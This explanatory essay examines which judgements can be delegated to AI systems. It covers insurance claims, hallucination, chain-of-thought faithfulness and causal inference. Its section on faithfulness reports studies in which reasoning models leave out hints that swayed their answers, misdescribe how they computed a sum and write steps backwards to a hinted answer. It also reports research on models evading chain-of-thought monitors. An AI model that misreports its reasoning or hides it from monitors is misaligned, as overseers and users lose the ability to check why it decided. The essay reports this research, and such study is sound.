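# Which judgements people can safely delegate to AI systems, and how to evaluate their outputs

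## What is handed over when a judgement is delegated to an AI system?

A judgement is a conclusion about a particular case that can't be reached just by applying a rule to the evidence. A doctor makes a judgement when she diagnoses a disease from symptoms, and so does a manager who picks one applicant out of forty. Calculating the sales tax on an invoice is not a judgement, because a rule gives the answer. People delegate a judgement to an AI system when they let the system's output determine part or all of the conclusion, even if someone reviews that output.

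IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reports that 84 percent of health insurers use AI for sensitive processes, including fraud detection and prior authorisation, in which an insurer agrees to pay for a treatment before it takes place. The figure comes from a 2024–25 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators. It shows little about how much judgement the insurers have delegated, because "using AI" can mean using a program to find the right page of a policy or to refuse payment for an operation.

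### The parts of a decision

Most decisions about a case involve six tasks: gathering the facts, predicting (estimating what is true but hidden, or what will happen next), weighing how good or bad each possible outcome would be, making the choice, giving reasons for it, and answering for the result.

Software can take over several parts of a judgement and leave the rest to people. Responsibility for the result is the hardest part to hand over. *Discovery Into Insurers' AI Use Should Stay Proportional* (Zaid, 2026) describes a June 2026 bulletin in which the Texas Department of Insurance reminded insurers that the same laws on discrimination, unfair practices and claims settlement apply whether or not AI made or supported the decision.

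Three economists at the University of Toronto have given the best-known account of the line between predicting and weighing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard problem of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action x. Its value depends on a state of the world θ that nobody can observe directly, and a payoff function u(x, θ) gives the value of each action in each state. A prediction is a signal s that narrows down the state, replacing the original probabilities F(θ) with better ones, F(θ|s). The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

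max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s)

Textbooks usually take u as known. Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know it, and they use "judgment" only for the effort of finding out. The ordinary meaning of "judgment" is much broader, so "weighing" is a clearer name for that effort.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent. If the bank is certain either way, the choice is obvious. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and by approving a fraud. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the bank $20 in lost custom and an approved fraud costs $500. Refusing is then the better choice once the probability of fraud passes 20/520, just under 4 percent. But if wrongly refused customers tend to close their accounts, so that a wrong refusal really costs $100, the threshold rises to 100/600, or about 17 percent.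 The same prediction, a 10 percent chance of fraud, should therefore lead the bank to refuse the payment under the first set of costs and approve it under the second.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that good weighing generally becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier to obtain, provided that the weighing is not too difficult. A summary of a later interview in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025) draws a sharper division, in which machines excel at prediction and only people can weigh values and trade-offs.

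That is too simple, partly because people can encode their weighing in software, as the 2019 chapter already shows. According to the chapter, a self-driving car works because someone has decided in advance what it should do in each situation. Likewise, once a bank has written "refuse above 4 percent" into its payment system, nobody weighs anything when the next customer's card is declined, because a person already did so, perhaps years ago, for an average customer.

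Prediction also involves weighing, because somebody has to choose what the system will predict. A company that wants software to find good employees must first define a good employee. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts this with spam filtering, where people roughly agree on which messages count as spam. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes how a health-care system chose the cost of care as its target and so produced racial disparities that it could have avoided. Cost is a poor measure of illness when some patients receive less care for the same condition. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that more data does not fix a flawed target, since the model only gets better at predicting it.

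People do ask AI systems to weigh moral questions for them, whether or not the systems do it well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly asked for moral verdicts on other people and seemed to accept them without reasoning of their own. These were severe examples, so they show that this happens, but not how often.

Some work also fits neither side of a two-way split between prediction and judgement. Marking an essay against a list of criteria is hardly a forecast, and the marker need not have decided which criteria matter. The computer scientist Richard Hill therefore uses four categories in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026): prediction, evaluation against a criterion, judgement about which grounds matter, and authorisation, which is the decision that those grounds are enough to act on. He separates them because a technology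 can make one much easier and leave the others as hard as before.

### How the two kinds of system produce an output

A predictive model estimates one defined outcome. Its makers collect past cases whose outcome they know, such as ten thousand insurance claims that investigators have marked as genuine or fraudulent. Training adjusts the model to pick up which features of a claim (its size, its timing, the age of the policy) tend to go with fraud. Given a new claim, the model returns a probability of fraud, say 0.03. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (2023) writes this as P(S|F), the probability of the outcome S given the features F. The same paper warns against confusing probability with value, and the model's estimate does not settle whether a 3 percent chance of fraud is low enough to pay the claim.

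A language model first learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, its developers refine it to answer questions and carry out tasks. When a user types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The answer may take the form of a diagnosis, a legal memo or a moral verdict. The probabilities apply to the wording, and an ordinary answer does not include an estimate of how likely its claims are to be true.

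Some of the claims will be hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular systems, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different plausible but incorrect title.

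Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of training. A model can learn spelling well in pretraining because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday questions. This prediction rests on a more general result, that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly double its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, by a tenth of a point.

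This does not make hallucination inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues want tests to stop penalising such replies. The explanation suggests being most careful with isolated facts that no pattern could supply, such as the citation of a minor court case, which reads just as smoothly when it is false.

The two kinds of system also mix. Companies now use language models to score and rank things, and Hill's article takes its title from Jev, a product of the firm TypeSafe AI that turns loosely organised information into decisions with probabilities attached, for other software to act on. A threshold can then determine which cases the software settles and which it passes to a person. (The claims about Jev's speed and cost are the vendor's own.)

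### Six degrees of delegation

How much a person hands over depends on what happens to the AI system's output. Suppose a storm cuts power to a house for two days, and the household claims 380 Australian dollars (AUD) for the spoiled contents of its freezer. The insurer could arrange the work in six ways. In the last three, "decides" means only that the system's output takes effect unless a person intervenes.

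| Degree | What the system does with the claim | What the claims handler does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Finds the policy, its limit for spoiled food and the record of the power cut | Assesses the claim and decides |
| Drafts | Writes a summary of the claim and a letter to the customer | Decides, then corrects or discards the draft |
| Recommends | Proposes paying AUD 380, with grounds | Accepts or rejects the proposal; no money moves until then |
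| Decides subject to veto | Schedules the payment for five o'clock | Can stop the payment before five |
| Decides with later review | Pays at once | Checks a sample of paid claims the following month |
| Decides with no review | Pays at once | Nothing, unless the customer complains |

The German insurer Allianz uses a system close to this example in Australia, called Project Nemo. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven AI agents, each with its own task, check matters such as coverage and signs of fraud. A person then makes the payout decision, so the agents' role is recommending. Allianz has automated more of the process in German pet insurance, where 49.7 percent of claims were fully automated in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Those claims belong in one of the last two rows of the table, depending on whether staff check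 a sample afterwards.

The largest step is from recommending to deciding subject to veto, because it changes what happens when the handler does nothing. If she is too busy to review a payment, it goes through instead of being delayed.

A job description can also understate how much is delegated. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) separates formal authority from effective influence, and counts human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. A handler with three hundred claims in the queue and a minute for each has the formal authority to refuse any of them, but she may approve whatever appears on the screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes this more likely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades systems by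 the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the level at which the user only approves. Even a system that only supplies information influences the decision. If it fails to retrieve the record of the power cut, the handler may turn down a valid claim.

The degree of delegation can also vary with the answer. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that since July 2026 Iowa has let AI carry out the initial review of a prior authorisation request, but AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity. From January 2027, a Georgia law will require a clinician to take part in a review before any refusal. Stricter rules for refusals make sense because a mistaken refusal can deprive the patient of a treatment, while a mistaken approval costs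 the insurer money.

### When the right answer arrives

Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, established independently of the system, that can be used to score its output. Sometimes it is available quickly. If a system finds no fracture in an X-ray, a more detailed scan or a second X-ray some days later will usually show whether the bone is broken.

Loans take years to repay, so a lender learns only gradually whether a borrower will repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, notes the same gap in university admissions, where grades exist only for applicants who were admitted and enrolled. He adds that people respond to the algorithm. Applicants learn what it rewards and fraudsters learn what it catches, so by the time the outcomes are known, they may describe a population that no longer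 exists.

For other judgements, such as whether a prison sentence was just, no later event shows whether they were right. A court can learn whether the offender committed another crime, but a system that predicts reoffending perfectly might still recommend unjust sentences. Similarly, Prat's university can check predicted grades against real ones, but it wants graduates who turn out inspiring, successful and ethical, and nobody is sure how grades relate to that.

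These differences determine how soon anyone can notice that a system is failing. A hospital can count missed fractures within weeks and withdraw the software, while a lender may issue three years of bad loans before the first defaults expose the fault. Sentencing has no error rate to count, so a claim that a system is "95 percent accurate" can only mean that it agreed with human judges 95 percent of the time, including when they shared the same mistakes. The value of later review therefore depends on the kind of case, even though it looks like a solid safeguard in the table above. An auditor can look up the power cut behind a freezer claim, but can only compare a sentence with a second opinion. Even the freezer claim can be only partly checked, because nobody may ever establish whether the freezer held AUD 380 worth of food.

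### What "safe" means

Delegating a judgement to an AI system is safe when the expected harm is acceptable compared with the realistic alternative. Safety cannot require that the system never make mistakes, because human experts make them too. The expected harm is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it would cause, summed over all kinds of error, plus any harm from delay. The realistic alternative is often a hurried specialist, and a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may have no one else to ask.

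Suppose handlers get 3 percent of the freezer claims wrong and the system gets 4 percent wrong (both rates are invented), and each mistake costs somebody AUD 200 on average. Errors then cost AUD 6 per claim with handlers and AUD 8 with the system. But the system is also faster. Allianz reports that automation cut the processing time for claims under AUD 500 from around seven days to less than one. If getting the money six days sooner is worth more than AUD 2 to a household with an empty freezer, the less accurate system does less harm.

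An average like this can mislead because handlers tend to make different mistakes, whereas one faulty system can repeat the same mistake in every similar claim on the same night. Adding more AI systems as checkers may help less than their number suggests. Hill cites a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together gave about as much information as two independent votes. The average also leaves out who bears the loss, and a saving for the insurer does not compensate a customer whose valid claim it refused.

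Almost any system looks good compared with no help at all, so the comparison also has to include other feasible degrees of delegation, such as letting the system recommend and paying a person to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes setting the degree separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a business research centre, likewise observes that the same AI capability can be safe in one context and risky in another.

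Both approaches need an estimate of how often the system errs and a person's judgement of how bad each error is. Hospitals can get the error rate for fractures from their records, and lenders can get part of theirs by waiting to see whether borrowers repay. No such rate exists for whether a criminal sentence is just, so any case for delegating that judgement would have to rest on something else.

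## Does a language model that gives reasons reach its answers by reasoning?

When a language model concludes that a landlord must return a deposit, it will usually give reasons, such as a clause in the lease and a rule of law. If a person gave these reasons, a reader could use them to check the conclusion, and they would also suggest how the person reached it. A model's reasons are much more useful for checking its conclusion than for learning how the model reached it. Models do reach some answers through intermediate steps, but the reasons they print are not always those steps.

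Reasoning here means reaching a conclusion through intermediate results on which the conclusion depends. A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas reasons her way to "Austin" if she works out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but not if she has memorised the answer. If she reasoned the same way but believed that Dallas was in California, she would answer "Sacramento". We can therefore test for reasoning by changing the intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes with it, without deciding whether a machine is conscious or understands anything.

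### How a model writes its reasons

To choose each word fragment, or token, a language model converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components of these layers. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that "it" can draw on a noun three lines earlier, and small neural networks process the information at each position. The stack outputs probabilities for the next token, then runs again for the one after it.

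A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in each run, which makes it hard to multiply 347 by 28 in a single run. A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer, spreads the work over many runs. The model can write that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and that 347 × 8 is 2,776, and then add the two to get 9,716. Each written result becomes part of the input for later runs, so the model can use it much as a person uses notes on scratch paper.

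Early chains of thought imitated worked solutions written by people. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises or code with automatic tests. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in its 2025 paper on the R1 model and reported that an experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from under 16 percent to over 70 percent on an American mathematics competition during training. R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew longer, and it began to recheck its own work, although nobody had given it worked solutions to copy.

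The reward in that experiment depended on the final answer and the format, not on whether the written steps had produced the answer. Such training favours chains of thought that help the model get answers right, but those chains can still include steps that play no part in the answer.

### Does training on text rule out reasoning?

A common argument holds that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts text. Spelled out, it runs:

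1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. A system trained to predict text learns only which words tend to go together.
3. A system that has learned only which words go together does not reason.

The claim about training is true of pretraining, but incomplete for models that developers have also rewarded for correct answers. The argument is also right that a table of word associations would not reason. Its claim about what a model learns from training is weak, because it infers how the model produces its answers from what training rewards.

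Learning to predict text can require learning a method, as addition shows. A model could memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are about 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, far too many for the training text to list, so a model that reliably predicts what follows "=" in those sums needs some method of adding. Training does not guarantee that the method is sound, since a shortcut that usually works gets nearly as much reward. Only evidence about how the model computes its answers can settle whether it has learned a sound method or a shortcut.

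Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the argument more technically in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, in which tokens are the points and learned probabilities are the links. On this account, an apparent conclusion is just where the walk ends. In their view, larger models predict text better but come no closer to forming beliefs about the world.

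The description is accurate, but it covers only the output. One could also assign probabilities to the next word of a person dictating a letter, and they wouldn't show whether she was reasoning. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object in *Beyond Epistemia* that the picture of a graph leaves out too much, because the probabilities come from representations that many layers of attention build from the context, not from fixed links between isolated words. Any reasoning would have to take place in those layers.

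### Six models rate the news

Quattrociocchi also worked on the main experiment behind this thesis. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked them to label each site reliable or unreliable, without defining either word. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against written criteria.

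The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites that it rated unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. The models made more of these errors on right-leaning sites than on sites in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training text, where extremist language and misinformation often occur together, rather than to a political preference.

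A second comparison used the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which also has a middle category. The models often agreed with these ratings more than 90 percent of the time on sites of high or low credibility, which were the easiest cases. On medium sites the models disagreed with one another, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three quarters of those sites unreliable.

Loru and colleagues then looked for signs of how the models had reached their labels. In one test they gave the models only a site's web address. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect result. Without the homepage, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the performance could therefore have come from what the models had learned about each outlet in training. That is a serious problem for anyone who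 wants to assess a new or obscure site, which has no reputation to recall. But a person who recognises a famous newspaper by its address also relies on memory, and a model's doing so in this task does not show that it can't reason in another.

Loru and colleagues also asked each model for keywords that explained its ratings. The models gave words such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy" for unreliable sites, and picked out "trump", "biden" and "deep state" as telling words on the pages themselves. The researchers treat these lists as indirect evidence that the models rely on word associations, but the evidence is very indirect because a keyword list is itself generated text. A human expert who had carefully studied a site's corrections policy might also give "transparency" as a keyword. To find out whether "deep state" affected a rating, a researcher would have to remove the phrase from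 the page, leave the rest alone and see whether the rating changed.

The last part of the study compared 50 lay people with AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two of its articles, and labelled the site. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups rated, the agents identified every unreliable site but also labelled many reliable ones unreliable, while the people's labels were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look for, while the people gave more weight to tone and writing style.

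Loru and colleagues suggest that people chose accuracy through deliberation and that the agents chose it through learned word patterns. The rankings cannot show this, since both groups made the same choice. Where their choices differed, the people paid more attention than the agents to the surface of the text.

The journal article says that models "may rely on lexical associations", but Sapienza University's press release, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, drops the "may". Quattrociocchi's Scientific American article, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, claims that models match human responses for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning". *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, adds that the human raters often withheld a firm judgement when the evidence was mixed. Yet the published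 procedure ended with everybody choosing between "reliable" and "unreliable". The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that agreement with experts on easy cases does not show that a model applied the experts' criteria.

### "Epistemia" and the replies to it

Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. Quattrociocchi and colleagues build a wider theory on this idea, dividing human judgement into seven stages and arguing that a language model lacks what people have at each: perception, a grasp of situations, lived experience, motives, causal models, awareness of uncertainty, and values. (Whether a system that learns correlations can answer causal questions is a separate problem.) They also explain that readers are vulnerable because people take fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. In a classic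 mock-trial experiment, jurors found confident witnesses more credible.

It is not entirely clear whether epistemia lies in AI systems or in how people interpret them. The 2025 paper attributes it to the systems' architecture rather than a quirk of psychology, so on this account it persists even when every answer is correct. The Scientific American article describes it as a flaw in how people interpret the systems. The article's version is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because she can change how she assesses it. For example, a tenant who looks up the lease clause that the model cited is no longer accepting plausible wording in place of evidence.

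Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison. It compares a person who has instruments, written records and colleagues who catch her mistakes with a bare model, without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. People often mistake correlations for causes and justify conclusions they reached on other grounds, and much of the reliability of human knowledge comes from institutions that correct them. Astronomers can learn from a telescope, even though it perceives nothing, because they know how to control and check its results. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore ask which operation people have handed to the model and where they verify the result.

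A more direct challenge came from Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have human-level intelligence. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that leading models have reached the first two. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they also answer the objection that models are "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without meaning. They argue mainly that we judge other people to be intelligent by what they do, often on weaker evidence than these models provide.

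Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without, and the birds could also sort pictures they had never seen. This did not show that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The example is a good warning against inferring too much from performance. But if outputs alone cannot show that a model reasons, the keywords and rankings in the news experiment cannot show that it doesn't, because they are outputs too.

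### Looking inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to observe the process itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to ideas people can recognise, such as Texas or state capitals. They traced how these features influenced one another as the model processed a prompt, then tested their findings by altering the features in the original model.

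Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas between the features for Dallas and the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore passed the test for reasoning given at the start of this section. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, so a single answer can come partly from reasoning and partly from association.

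The researchers also found evidence of planning. When asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model activated "rabbit" as a candidate rhyme before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. A model that chooses one token at a time can evidently still prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

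The same project produced the clearest case of a false explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

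Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer, and it can vary from question to question. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features in the model for the intermediate step it had written down. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted number.

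The findings also count against one of the seven supposed gaps. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc write that models have no internal monitors of uncertainty and must always produce an answer. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that makes it decline to answer by default. Features for familiar names switch this circuit off. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess. The mechanism is a kind of monitor, though it is crude and can misfire on a name that is merely familiar.

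Anthropic was studying its own product. Its method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on, and even on those it captured a small fraction of the computation. The examples show that a language model can take real intermediate steps and can misdescribe its own method. They do not show how often either happens, and no user could analyse a legal memo this way.

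### Do models admit what influenced them?

Another Anthropic team measured one kind of unfaithfulness more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, or an answer placed in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

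Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the hint was presented as improperly obtained information, Claude acknowledged it 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised the rate of mentions at first, but it then levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

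These rates apply to prompts that contained a hint, an easy shortcut that a model can follow without writing anything down. They do not mean that three quarters of a model's written reasoning is false. The models tested were released in early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Long calculations are different because the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) tested models on tasks that were too hard for them to do without writing out their reasoning. The models could hide what they were doing only with considerable help. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a long equation than of why it preferred one job applicant to another. Many of the judgements people want to delegate are like the choice between applicants, where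 the verdict is short and many details in the file could have influenced it.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Even if written steps help a model reach its answer, they may stop helping as problems become longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with puzzles they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

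On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than those trained to write long chains of thought. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not acquired a general ability to solve problems.

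Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the failures came from the test. Some river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks has 32,767 moves, too many for the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models he tried did well.

The objection about river crossings is decisive for the puzzles it covers. The output limit explains less, because the models already failed at around ten disks, where the solution has 1,023 moves and should fit. But a single wrong move counted as failure. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete all 1,023 moves only about 36 percent of the time, and the 4,095 moves for twelve disks less than 2 percent of the time. A small, steady error rate can therefore make the score collapse suddenly without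 any sudden loss of ability. Someone who needs a long procedure carried out perfectly would still do better to have the model write a program and run that.

### Proofs that a program can check

Open problems in mathematics provide a stronger test, because they have no published solution for a model to memorise. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes an early example, in which two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, produced a proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A person operated the systems, which wrote the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language.

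Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, or whether the author found it by insight or by trying thousands of combinations. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask, because Lean cannot check that.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, argue that AI solutions to Erdős problems mainly reflect rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and that some of the problems remained open because few people had worked on them. These are reasonable doubts about how original or general the systems are. But they do not make a proof less valid, and recombining known techniques into a new proof takes more than recalling an answer.

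Most judgements cannot be checked in Lean, because they depend on facts about the world and on terms with no exact definition. But users can treat a model's reasons as an argument and examine its parts. A tenant can check whether the cited law exists, whether it covers her kind of lease and whether the conclusion follows. If the law does not exist, the explanation gives her no support for the conclusion, however fluent it is. She can judge whether the argument holds without knowing how the model produced it.

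The reasons a model gives can help people check its answer, but they are much weaker evidence of what produced it. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a job applicant because she has never managed a team. The recruiter can confirm this from her CV and decide whether the job requires it. But he cannot conclude that this is why the model recommended rejecting her, since it may have responded to the name of her university and then written a more respectable reason. To find out, he would have to change the university in the file, leave everything else the same and see whether the recommendation changed.

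## Can a system that learns correlations explain why things happen?

Changing the name of the university in an applicant's file can show what caused a model to reject her, but not whether graduates of that university do the job worse, or why. A predictive model learns about the world through correlations, which are patterns of things that tend to occur together. Correlations are enough for many forecasts, but explaining why something happened, or what would have prevented it, also requires an experiment or some knowledge of causes.

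### Three questions about one patient

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) divides questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

- Association: how likely is a patient like her to die? Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among patients for whom we observe x.
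- Intervention: how likely is she to die if the doctor sends her home? This is P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody sets x instead of merely observing it.
- Counterfactual: the doctor sent her home and she died. Would she have lived if he had admitted her? This is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability of y had x happened, given that x′ and y′ actually did.

We can answer the association question directly from records of past patients, but the same records can mislead us about the intervention because doctors chose whom to send home. If they mostly chose patients who looked well, few of those patients will have died, which is little guide to how a sicker woman would fare at home. A randomised trial removes the doctors' choice from the comparison because chance decides who goes home.

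Even a perfect trial may not answer the counterfactual question. Suppose half the patients treated at home died, and so did half of those treated in hospital. The hospital may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have saved everyone who would have died at home and killed everyone who would have survived at home. Both cases would produce the same trial results, but only in the second would admission have saved the woman who died at home. Pearl notes that civil courts depend on such questions, since a defendant is liable if the injury would probably not have happened but for his action.

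Pearl argues that no amount of information from one level is enough to answer questions from a higher one. In 2018 he concluded that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered. The limit depends on what a system learns from. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary training on collected cases at the level of association, and bandit algorithms, which try out actions and record the results, at the level of intervention.

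### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, but that a simpler system that produced readable rules had wrongly learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

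The researchers asked doctors about the rule. According to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that they also died less often because people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

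Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Mortality on the ward | Mortality in intensive care | Share sent to intensive care | Observed mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |

The observed mortality rate for asthmatics is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 percent, and for the others it is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.2 percent. Asthmatics have higher mortality in both places, yet die less often overall because most of them get the better treatment. If a hospital stopped sending them to intensive care because of the 6.5 percent figure, their mortality would rise to 20 percent.

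The model's forecast was correct as long as doctors kept treating asthmatics as they had before. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) therefore calls such a model good for a health insurer, which only needs to know how many patients will die under existing care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment, because her choice can remove the care that made the forecast correct.

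The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they rejected the neural networks because they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which gives each feature a visible weight. The regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

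### When something else causes both

In the asthma case, intensive care was a mediator, meaning a step between having asthma and surviving. People often call this confounding, but strictly, confounding is a misleading association between two things that arises because a third factor affects both, and intensive care did not cause anyone's asthma. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is named after the standard example of confounding, in which ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both.

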